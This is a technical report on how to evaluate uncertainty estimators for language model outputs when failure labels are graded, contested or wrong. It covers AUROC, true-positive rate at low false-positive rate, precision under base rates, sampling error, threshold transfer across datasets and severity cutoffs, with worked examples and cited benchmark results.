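# Evaluating uncertainty estimators for language model outputs when ground truth is not binary

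## Uncertainty estimators and three ways in which ground truth can fail to be binary

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is right, so people who rely on these models want to know which outputs to distrust. An uncertainty estimator is a procedure that gives each output a number, the uncertainty score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be a failure, meaning an output that does not meet the standard of its task.

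Users of the score usually set a threshold. In the basic setup described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers, the estimator scores the answer, and if the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the user sees "I do not know" instead. Researchers test an estimator by running it on outputs that somebody has already judged and checking whether the failures got the high scores. Two common measures are AUROC (the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure) and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (the share of failures caught when the threshold flags almost no good outputs). *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) points out that both measures need a binary definition of failure. This requirement does little harm for a question with one right answer, but it is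 much harder to meet for a summary or a research proposal.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a language model receives two requests. The first is "What is the target of Sotorasib?", an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the right answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. The model may give that answer on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, with only the random seed changed. The second request is "Write a two-page research proposal on how coral larvae choose where to settle."

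In both cases the estimator takes in the request and the model's output. Depending on how much access its user has, it may also take in the token probabilities, the model's internal activations, or further outputs sampled for the same request. It returns a single number. For the drug question, a high number clearly means that the protein in the answer may be wrong. For the proposal, it could mean that the experiment cannot answer the question, that a cited finding does not exist, or that a funder would reject the proposal, and the user cannot tell which from the number.

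Estimators also differ in whether they score a question or a single answer to it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write U(x) for the uncertainty of a question x and C(x, s) for the confidence in one answer s. The literature often treats one as the reverse of the other. That is roughly right for the drug question, because if the answers vary, most of them are wrong. But a model asked for the coral proposal ten times may write ten different proposals, all of them respectable. The variation is then large, but it is very weak evidence about the quality of the one proposal that gets submitted.

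### The main families of estimator

Sequence probability is the simplest estimator. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. A low product means a high uncertainty score. Because the product shrinks with every extra token, many implementations average the tokens' log-probabilities instead. This correction has had some empirical success but, as Farquhar and colleagues admit, has little theoretical justification.

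Another family of estimators measures the spread across repeated samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model classifies each as entailing the other. The score is the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c.

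Another estimator is the confidence a model states when asked, for example as a percentage next to its answer. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Stated confidence tends to be too high, which Xia and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback.

The last type of estimator is a classifier trained on the language model's internal activations. A researcher collects outputs with known verdicts and fits a small model, often a logistic regression, to predict the verdict from the hidden states. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) fit their classifiers to semantic entropy instead of verdicts, which removes the need for repeated sampling at test time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some classifiers use only the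 activations from the question, before the model answers.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows how semantic entropy changes the result by grouping answers with the same meaning. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

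The best family of estimators is less settled than it looked two years ago. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with roughly 0.69 to 0.70 for plain entropy, P(True) and a classifier on hidden states (guessing gives 0.5). But *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a score, computed from the token entropies of a single output, whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of multi-sample methods across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models.

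The families also disagree about which outputs to flag. On a set of school science questions, Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of items that each of three methods scored as most uncertain: semantic entropy, a graph-based measure of spread, and P(True). For any two methods, only 8% to 22% of the items in their combined lists appeared on both. Sampling methods also miss the errors of a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, because its answers show no spread. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that mainstream methods measure self-consistency and have no connection to correctness. They exempt classifiers trained on real verdicts, which seems right, though such classifiers inherit any flaws in those verdicts.

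### Ranking, calibration and which class is positive

An estimator ranks well if failures get higher scores than non-failures. It is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of failure, so that three in ten outputs with a score of 0.3 fail.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers and twenty are wrong. An estimator that assigns 0.02 to every wrong answer and 0.01 to every right one ranks them perfectly, but anyone who reads its scores as probabilities of error will expect about one wrong answer instead of twenty. An estimator that assigns 0.2 to all hundred answers is calibrated on this set but cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

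Many raw scores cannot be assessed for calibration because they are not probabilities. An entropy of 0.33, for example, is not the probability of any event. Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to calibration measures for a related reason. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and nobody can add up the probabilities of every string that would express the right answer. AUROC uses only the ranking of scores, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales. However, a good AUROC does not show how many failures to expect at a given score.

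Measuring either ranking or calibration requires a verdict on each output. Liu and colleagues call the rule that produces this verdict the correctness function, and they warn that the choice of rule strongly affects an experiment's conclusions. The recorded verdict is the label, and whoever or whatever assigns it is the assessor, which may be a person, another language model or a formula. Kuhn and colleagues used a formula that counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. This converted a continuous score into a yes or no. Their results on short factual answers held up under other matching rules, but such rules can't be applied to a two-page proposal because it has no reference answer.

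This report treats failures as the positive class and high scores as predicting failure, so a false positive is a false alarm on a good output. Chen and colleagues do the same. Many papers treat correct answers as positive, and some use both conventions. Farquhar and colleagues describe AUROC in one place as detecting incorrect answers and in another as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The two descriptions give the same number because both the positive class and the direction of the score are reversed. Kuhn and colleagues reverse only the class, defining AUROC as the chance that a correct answer has higher *uncertainty* than an incorrect one. Read literally, this definition would give a perfect estimator a score of 0, but they add that higher is better, so it is presumably a slip.

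Even a consistent flip of the positive class changes what the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures. If failures are positive, a false-positive rate of 1% means that the estimator flags one good output in a hundred, and the true-positive rate is the share of failures it catches. If correct answers are positive, the same 1% means that it accepts one failure in a hundred, and the true-positive rate is the share of good outputs it accepts. An estimator can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so two papers that both report a "TPR at 1% FPR" may not be comparable.

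### Degrees, disputes and wrong labels

Suppose five assessors each mark an output as pass or fail, and three pass it. The same three-to-two split can come from quite different situations, but people tend to call the output ambiguous, or its label noisy, without looking further.

A model summarises a ten-page report of a clinical trial and, in a side remark, says the trial started in March when it started in April. All five assessors notice the error and consider it minor. Their form allows only "pass" or "fail", and three choose "pass" while two choose "fail". This is a graded outcome, because the failure has degrees and the assessors disagree only about how severe an error must be for the summary to fail. If they had rated severity from 0 to 10, they might all have agreed on a 1 or 2.

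Suppose five marine biologists assess the coral proposal. Three pass it because the experiment is cheap and certain to yield data. The other two fail it because they think nobody would learn anything important from the answer. All five have read the same proposal and know the same literature. This is a contested outcome, on which competent assessors with the same information give different verdicts. A finer scale or a larger panel would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

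The last example is a four-page proof that applies a theorem about finite sets to a set that may be infinite. Two readers notice this and fail the proof, while the other three miss it and pass the proof. The argument does not establish its conclusion. This is a matter of fact, so the three passing labels are label errors. A majority vote would preserve the error, but either of the two dissenters could correct it in a minute by pointing to the line where the theorem is misapplied.

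The soft label, meaning the share of assessors who called the output a failure, is 0.4 in all three cases. For the summary, this number does not measure how severe the slip is. For the proposal, it reflects who happened to be on the panel. For the proof, the true value is 1. Unanimous labels can also be wrong. If the flaw in the proof had been a little subtler, all five readers would have passed it, and the label would have looked like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

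*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of how poorly raw labels separate error from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, presented anonymously and with their own mixed in. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason. By that test, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one error. After the errors were removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. The original labels therefore contained both errors and legitimate disagreement, and separating the two took written reasons and a second round of judgments.

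Even then, the study did not fully separate errors from legitimate disagreement. In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper insert can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and withdrew the label in the second round, but two colleagues accepted the annotator's original reason. The study's rule counts the label as an error, even though a majority of the annotator's peers accepted it. The rule also misses mistakes that annotators still believe, so these stay in the data.

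The 37.6% figure should not be applied to other datasets either, because the pairs came from items on which earlier annotators had already disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a rather different balance for two collections of human judgements on model replies, in which more than 30% of the examples show disagreement and pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those. Disagreement is also not limited to subjective tasks. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that labels for a single item vary in a wide range of applications, even when the same annotator labels it twice.

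### Fuzzy tasks

A fuzzy task is one that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgement may be systematically wrong. This definition combines two properties that *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an argument about handing AI safety research to AI agents, treats separately. There, a task is fuzzy if it lacks clear evaluation criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy in that sense, because it is difficult to spell out what makes something a bus, but it is not hard to supervise, because people get it right. *benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI agents on software tasks, uses "fuzzy" for anything hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even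 when the goal is known.

Any of the three cases can occur in a fuzzy task. Missing criteria lead to contested outcomes and leave no agreed threshold for graded ones. Systematically wrong judgement produces label errors that are especially hard to detect, because assessors who share a blind spot will agree with one another. The coral proposal might well combine all three cases, with a misquoted date, a disputed claim to importance, and a confound in the design that no reviewer notices. Scoring an estimator against a single pass or fail label for the proposal would not distinguish between these problems.

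Label errors can also occur on tasks that are not fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, one where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. They also list convincing but false proofs among the errors that frontier models already make. A tired reader can accept such a proof even though the standard for correctness is clear.

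## AUROC and true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate when failures are binary

Even when every case has an undisputed answer and every output is correctly labeled as a failure or a success, two estimators with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness.

### Building the ROC curve

An estimator has scored eight outputs, four of which failed. Its user picks a threshold and flags every output that scores at or above it. At each threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the four failures that are flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the four good outputs that are flagged.

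| Threshold | Output(s) with this score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | failure | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | failure | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | good | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | failure | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | one failure, one good | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | good | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plotting these pairs with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A threshold above 0.90 flags nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, each failure it passes moves the curve up by a quarter, and each good output moves it right by a quarter. The two outputs at 0.40 are flagged together, so the curve moves diagonally there. It ends at (1, 1), where every output is flagged. A perfect estimator's curve goes straight up to (0, 1) and then right to (1, 1). A score unrelated to failure gives, on average, the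 diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

### AUROC as an area and as a probability

AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve has height 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, which contributes 0.125. Over the next quarter it rises from 0.75 to 1, which adds about 0.219. Over the remaining half it has height 1, which adds 0.5. The total is about 0.84.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four failures and four good outputs make 16 pairs. The failures at 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all four good outputs, the failure at 0.60 outscores three, and the failure at 0.40 outscores two and ties with one. With the tie counted as a half, the total is 13.5 out of 16, or 0.84. The two calculations agree because the steps of the curve divide the unit square into 16 cells, one for each pair. A cell lies under the curve if the failure in its pair has the higher score, and a tie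 cuts its cell in half along the diagonal.

In general, let the failures have scores u₁, …, uₘ and the good outputs v₁, …, vₙ. Then, in the form given by Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*,

AUROC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(uᵢ > vⱼ) + ½ · 1(uᵢ = vⱼ) ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The formula depends only on which of two scores is larger, so AUROC stays the same if we double every score, take logarithms of positive scores, or make any other change that preserves their order.

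The base rate (the share of all outputs that are failures) also has no effect, because TPR uses only the failures and FPR only the good outputs. Replacing each good output in the example with ten copies would lower the base rate from 50% to 9% but leave every point on the curve where it was. The curve stays the same only if the added good outputs resemble the old ones. In practice, a lower base rate often comes from easier questions, which may well change the scores too.

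AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores or the base rate of failures, so it is easy to compare across estimators and datasets, but it gives little information about how useful an estimator is for a particular application. Gneiting and Walz describe AUROC as a measure of *potential* predictive ability and say that judging a predictor's actual value in an application requires distinctly different methods.

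AUROC is usually computed over all questions pooled together, so most of the pairs it compares match a failure on one question with a good output on another. An estimator can therefore have a high AUROC because it separates hard questions from easy ones, even if it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has this limitation because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

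### Fixing the false-positive rate

The other measure looks at a single point near the left edge of the ROC curve. To find the TPR at 1% FPR:

1. Collect the scores of the good outputs and sort them from high to low.
2. Set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. With 300 good outputs, that is the third highest score.
3. Count the failures that score at or above this threshold and divide by the number of failures.

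Only the good outputs determine the threshold. In the eight-output example, flagging one good output gives an FPR of 25%. The threshold must therefore be just above 0.70, which flags two of the four failures, so the TPR at 1% FPR is 0.5. With fewer than 100 good outputs, a 1% FPR limit is the same as a limit of zero, and a reliable result requires many more than 100.

Tied scores can also make a low FPR unattainable. If a model reports 95% confidence on a tenth of its good answers and never reports lower confidence, the smallest possible non-zero FPR is 10%. Semantic entropy computed from a few samples has a similar problem, because the samples can be grouped in only a few ways and many outputs share the maximum score.

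### Two estimators with an AUROC of 0.80

Estimator A gives 60% of the failures higher scores than any good output. Its scores for the other 40% have the same distribution as its scores for good outputs. Its ROC curve therefore rises to a TPR of 0.6 at an FPR of 0 and then runs straight to (1, 1).

Estimator B gives 60% of the good outputs lower scores than any failure, but cannot separate the other 40% from failures. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and then stays flat.

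The area under A's curve is the average of 0.6 and 1, which is 0.80. The area under B's curve is also 0.80, the sum of a triangle of area 0.2 and a rectangle of area 0.6. The two are equally good by AUROC.

At 1% FPR, A catches 60.4% of failures and B catches 2.5%, because A is good at identifying some outputs as certainly bad. B is good at identifying some outputs as certainly fine, so catching 95% of failures means flagging only 38% of the good outputs with B, compared with 87.5% with A. The curves cross at an FPR of about 29%, with A better at lower FPRs and B better at higher ones.

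### Why a paper must state its positive class

If we treat correct answers as the positive class and reverse the scores, so that a high score means confidence, the TPR becomes the fraction of correct answers accepted, which is 1 minus the old FPR. The FPR becomes the fraction of failures accepted, which is 1 minus the old TPR. Every point (x, y) on the old curve therefore moves to (1 − y, 1 − x).

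This change moves the corner of A's curve from (0, 0.6) to (0.4, 1) and the corner of B's curve from (0.4, 1) to (0, 0.6). The two estimators swap curves, so both AUROCs stay at 0.80. A paper that treats failures as positive would report TPRs at 1% FPR of 60.4% for A and 2.5% for B, while a paper that treats correct answers as positive would report these values swapped, from the same outputs and scores.

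Xia and colleagues treat correct answers as the positive class. They point out that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy and a related method have a TPR above 0 at an FPR of 0, because the most confident fifth of answers were all correct. This result is useful to someone who wants to accept a batch of answers without reading them. A reader who assumed that failures were the positive class would conclude that these methods catch some failures without false alarms, which is a different claim and may be false.

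*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to measure how well uncertainty predicts *incorrect* outputs. Its AUROCs are comparable with those of Xia and colleagues, because AUROC stays the same when both the positive class and the direction of the score are reversed. TPRs at 1% FPR from the two groups would not be comparable, because the same reversal can change them.

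Reversing only the class or only the scores turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, so values below 0.5 need an explanation. Taparia and colleagues report several such values. One of their estimators paraphrases the question and measures how much the answers vary, and it has an AUROC of 0.334 for the model Gemma 3 27B on GSM8K. This is as far from chance as 0.666, although they describe it as a weak signal. Taken at face value, it means that when a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, the correct answer has the higher uncertainty in about two thirds of pairs. Reversed classes or scores are an unlikely cause, because the same estimator and model have an AUROC of 0.761 on trivia questions. A small number of failures could produce such a value by accident. Errors in the labels could also produce it, since a word-overlap rule determined which mathematical answers were correct.

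### From the false-positive rate to the share of flags that are right

A person who reviews flagged outputs cares about precision, the share of flags that fall on real failures. Precision depends on the base rate π:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are failures. A threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate then flags 98 of the 9,800 good outputs. Estimator A also flags about 121 failures, so 55% of its flagged outputs are failures. Estimator B flags five failures, so about 5% of its flagged outputs are failures, and its user reads roughly twenty good outputs for each failure found.

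The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a flag is right are the base-rate odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. At a 2% base rate, the base-rate odds are 1 to 49, so an estimator needs a TPR more than 49 times its FPR for most of its flags to be right. Very few estimators get near that ratio unless the threshold is extremely strict.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a real example. It tests tools that check whether the references in scientific papers exist, using a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries. Some entries are genuine records from a computer science database, and others are hallucinated citations, most of them produced by altering real records or by asking a language model to invent new ones. The tools don't estimate a model's own uncertainty, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives results on the benchmark's main split of 1,119 entries, with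 precision calculated for two assumed base rates.

| Tool | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% base rate | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| Lookup of the article's identifier (DOI) only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
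| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based checker bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat the checker's figures as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking.

About 87% of Opus 4.7's flags are right on the benchmark, where 54% of the entries are hallucinated. At a 2% base rate, with the same TPR and FPR, only 10.7% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches slightly more hallucinations than Opus 4.7, but at a 2% base rate about 97 of every 100 of its flags would be on genuine references. A low FPR doesn't guarantee high precision either. The DOI lookup has the lowest FPR in the table, but its precision is only in the middle because it catches so few hallucinations.

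The 2% base rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high. An audit of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers, or about 1%. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the share of individual references that are fabricated must be well below that. At a base rate of 0.5%, the precision of Opus 4.7 falls to 2.9%.

AUROC would not have shown most of this. When Kim and colleagues ranked the entries by each model's stated confidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large had similar AUROCs on the same split (0.739, 0.741 and 0.744). But their verdicts had FPRs of 10%, 62% and 25%, which give precisions of 9.3%, 2.9% and 5.5% at a 2% base rate.

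Some researchers summarise precision over all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. For a random score this area is roughly the base rate, so it should be interpreted alongside the base rate. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested a classifier that uses a model's hidden states to find the rare tokens where hallucinated passages begin. The classifier's AUROC was 0.895, but its precision-recall area was only 0.362, compared with 0.024 for guessing. This is a large improvement on guessing, but the AUROC alone would make the classifier seem much closer to reliable.

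The opposite can happen when failures are common. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. One detector had a precision-recall area of 73%, which looks high only because 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinated. Its AUROC was 37%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

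### Sampling error in the tail

A threshold at 1% FPR depends on very few outputs. With 300 good outputs, it is set by the third highest score, and a different 300 would give a different threshold. The *true* FPR at that threshold, the share of all future good outputs it would flag, therefore depends on which good outputs happened to be in the sample.

When a threshold is set at a score of a given rank in a sample, its true FPR varies from sample to sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution, which depends only on the sample size and the rank, provided that future outputs come from the same source and no scores are tied. If the threshold is the third highest of 300 scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(3, 298) distribution. Its mean is almost exactly 1%, but its central 95% interval runs from about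 0.2% to 2.4%.

Estimator B's TPR is 2.5 times its FPR, so its true TPR at this threshold could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6%. Estimator A's TPR barely changes because its curve is nearly flat there, but its precision changes a lot. At a 2% base rate, about 86% of A's flags are correct if the true FPR is 0.2%, and 34% if it is 2.4%.

The interval narrows slowly as data is added. The same guide recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but its illustration uses an error rate of 10%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 good outputs still give an interval from about 0.5% to 1.7%, and 3,000 give one from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

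Guaranteeing a false-positive rate (FPR) below 1% is harder, because a method that meets the target on average can still exceed it much of the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice of choosing the most lenient threshold that meets the target on the sample. With a target of 5%, only about half of 1,000 simulated datasets produced a classifier whose true FPR was under 5%. Cross-validation did no better.

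Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold by calculating the chance of a violation. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n good scores, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ.

With the threshold at the third highest of 300 scores (k = 298) and α = 1%, the chance of a violation is 42%. To get it below 5%, the user has to raise the threshold to the highest score. With fewer than 299 good outputs, no threshold taken from their scores keeps the chance below 5%. The minimum number of good outputs is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where δ is the tolerated chance of a violation. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) applies this formula with α = 5% and the same δ, and gets 59.

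Having few failures also makes the measured TPR imprecise. With 50 failures and a true TPR of 60%, the measured TPR will typically be off by about seven percentage points, even if the threshold is exactly right.

AUROC is usually steadier than the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate because it uses every output, but it can still be noisy when either class is small. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four hallucination detectors on two small language models, with 200 trivia questions for each. One model answered only 12 questions correctly and the other only 5, so the 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. A simple word-overlap baseline had the highest AUROC on one model (0.836), and semantic entropy had the highest on the other (0.892). The study rightly treats the baseline as statistically tied with the more elaborate methods.

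### Whether a threshold holds on another dataset

All of the intervals above assume that future outputs resemble the ones that set the threshold. A deployed estimator will usually see something else.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for 19 estimators. They treated failures as positive. For each target TPR between 0 and 1, they found the threshold that met it on 500 calibration questions, applied that threshold to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and recorded how far the achieved TPR was from the target. They call the average gap over all targets the average recall error. The calibration questions came from TriviaQA itself, NaturalQA (another set of factual questions), or GSM8K (mathematics problems). The table shows one or two estimators from each main family, with Llama-3-8B as the model.

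| Estimator | Threshold from TriviaQA | From NaturalQA | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Classifier on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

With an error of 0.255, someone who aims to catch 60% of failures might easily catch 35% or 85%. Bakman and colleagues found that only three methods, including semantic entropy, had consistently low error across the calibration sets. Stated confidence missed its targets even when the dataset didn't change, probably because models tend to give the same few round numbers and no threshold can split a large group of tied answers.

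When the calibration questions came from the same dataset, most methods had errors below 0.05 with Llama-3-8B, but only one of 16 did with GPT-4o-mini. Bakman and colleagues' statement that most methods stay below 0.05 is therefore true only of Llama-3-8B. With GPT-4o-mini, the threshold from NaturalQA worked better than the one from TriviaQA for ten of the 16 methods. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o-mini fails on fewer trivia questions, so its thresholds are based on fewer failures. These errors are in the TPR, averaged over all targets. They do not show how far a 1% FPR would drift, which depends on the few highest-scoring good outputs in the new dataset.

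Later studies disagree about how bad the problem is. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines systems that answer only when an uncertainty threshold allows it. Two of the models answered no questions when a threshold from one multiple-choice benchmark was used on another. Nothing was answered either when the threshold was moved from one set of open questions to TriviaQA, however many TriviaQA examples the researchers added. The researchers conclude that such datasets are structurally incompatible for threshold transfer. That seems too strong, since a failure that persists after adding examples from the new dataset may have a cause other than the borrowed threshold.

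*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Thresholds set on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, also kept the error rate roughly on target on FactScore, a similar benchmark, though less closely than on LongFact. The two datasets ask for similar writing, which may be why the thresholds carried over.

A model's operating point can change even when the model name and prompt stay the same. When Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 on their main split in May 2026, its FPR was 7.2%. In September, with the same entries, prompt and settings, it was 15.4%. The TPR also rose, from 75% to 91%, but precision at a 2% base rate fell from about 18% to 11%. Newer material caused larger shifts. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data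 ended.

Kim and colleagues argue that a benchmark's ranking of tools by precision carries over unchanged to any base rate. This is algebraically correct only if each tool's TPR and FPR stay constant, because changing the base rate then multiplies every tool's odds by the same factor. In their own experiments, however, both rates change.

### Which measure fits which decision

The right measure depends on how much a missed failure costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost per output, counted in false alarms, is

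π · r · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR.

This example uses estimators A and B again, with a base rate of 2% and each at the threshold that minimises this cost. If a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, A does best by flagging only the failures it can catch without false alarms, at a cost of 0.08 per output. B does best by flagging nothing, at a cost of 0.20. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, A's lowest cost is 0.80, while B can catch every failure by flagging 40% of the good outputs, at a cost of 0.39. A has the lower cost when r is below 49, and B does when r is above 49.

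TPR at a low FPR suits cases where failures are rare, reviewers are few, and missing a failure is not disastrous. An example is a conference that screens tens of thousands of references, especially because each false alarm means wrongly accusing a named author. The fixed FPR should depend on how many false alarms reviewers can handle. There is nothing special about 1%, which means 1,000 false alarms a day if there are 100,000 good outputs a day.

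If misses are the main worry, it makes more sense to fix a high TPR and compare FPRs. In Tong and colleagues' example of cancer diagnosis, telling a sick patient that they are healthy is much worse than the reverse, so they limit the rate of that error and then minimise the other. Kim and colleagues prefer a tool with a high TPR, despite its many false alarms, if a fabricated reference in print would be very damaging or if a later human check will remove the false alarms.

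AUROC is most useful early on, when researchers want to know whether a new score contains any information about failure but haven't decided how to use it. It is also the safer choice for small test sets, which have too few examples in the tail to set a threshold reliably at a 1% false-positive rate. It is a poor way to choose between two estimators for a known job, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use for that job.

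The cost calculation treats all failures as equally bad. That assumption is questionable even in citation checking, where the benchmark counts both an invented paper and a real paper with the wrong venue as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues also tested a two-stage tool that sends a language model the entries bibtex-updater cannot decide. On the original labels, it did better than bibtex-updater alone. When they instead counted flags on real works with wrong details as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone did better.

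## Measures for failures that come in degrees

Suppose every output is rated for severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible). Even if nobody disputes the ratings, AUROC and the TPR at a low FPR require binary labels, so researchers usually choose a threshold and count every output at or above it as a failure. Many rate quality instead of severity, in which case severity is 1 minus quality.

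### What a cut hides

Here are five outputs with agreed severities. An estimator has ranked them from 1 (least uncertain) to 5 (most uncertain).

| Output | Severity | Uncertainty rank |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.2 | 4 |
| R | 0.4 | 2 |
| S | 0.7 | 3 |
| T | 1.0 | 5 |

The estimator's only mistake is that it assigns higher uncertainty to Q, which is nearly harmless, than to R and S, which are worse. The effect on AUROC depends on where the severity cutoff is set.

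| Severity that counts as failure | Failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | Q, R, S, T | 1.00 |
| 0.4 or more | R, S, T | 0.67 |
| 0.7 or more | S, T | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | T | 1.00 |

AUROC compares only outputs on opposite sides of the cut. Q, R and S are all failures with the cut at 0.2 and all non-failures with the cut at 1.0, so in both cases their order among themselves does not affect AUROC. The same scores and severities can therefore support a claim of perfect or mediocre ranking, depending on the cut.

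The threshold for counting an answer as correct varies a good deal between papers. Kuhn and colleagues set it at 0.3 on a word-overlap score. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, had GPT-3.5 rate each answer between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as correct. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, call the choice of threshold "quite arbitrary" and say it makes the results of different papers incomparable.

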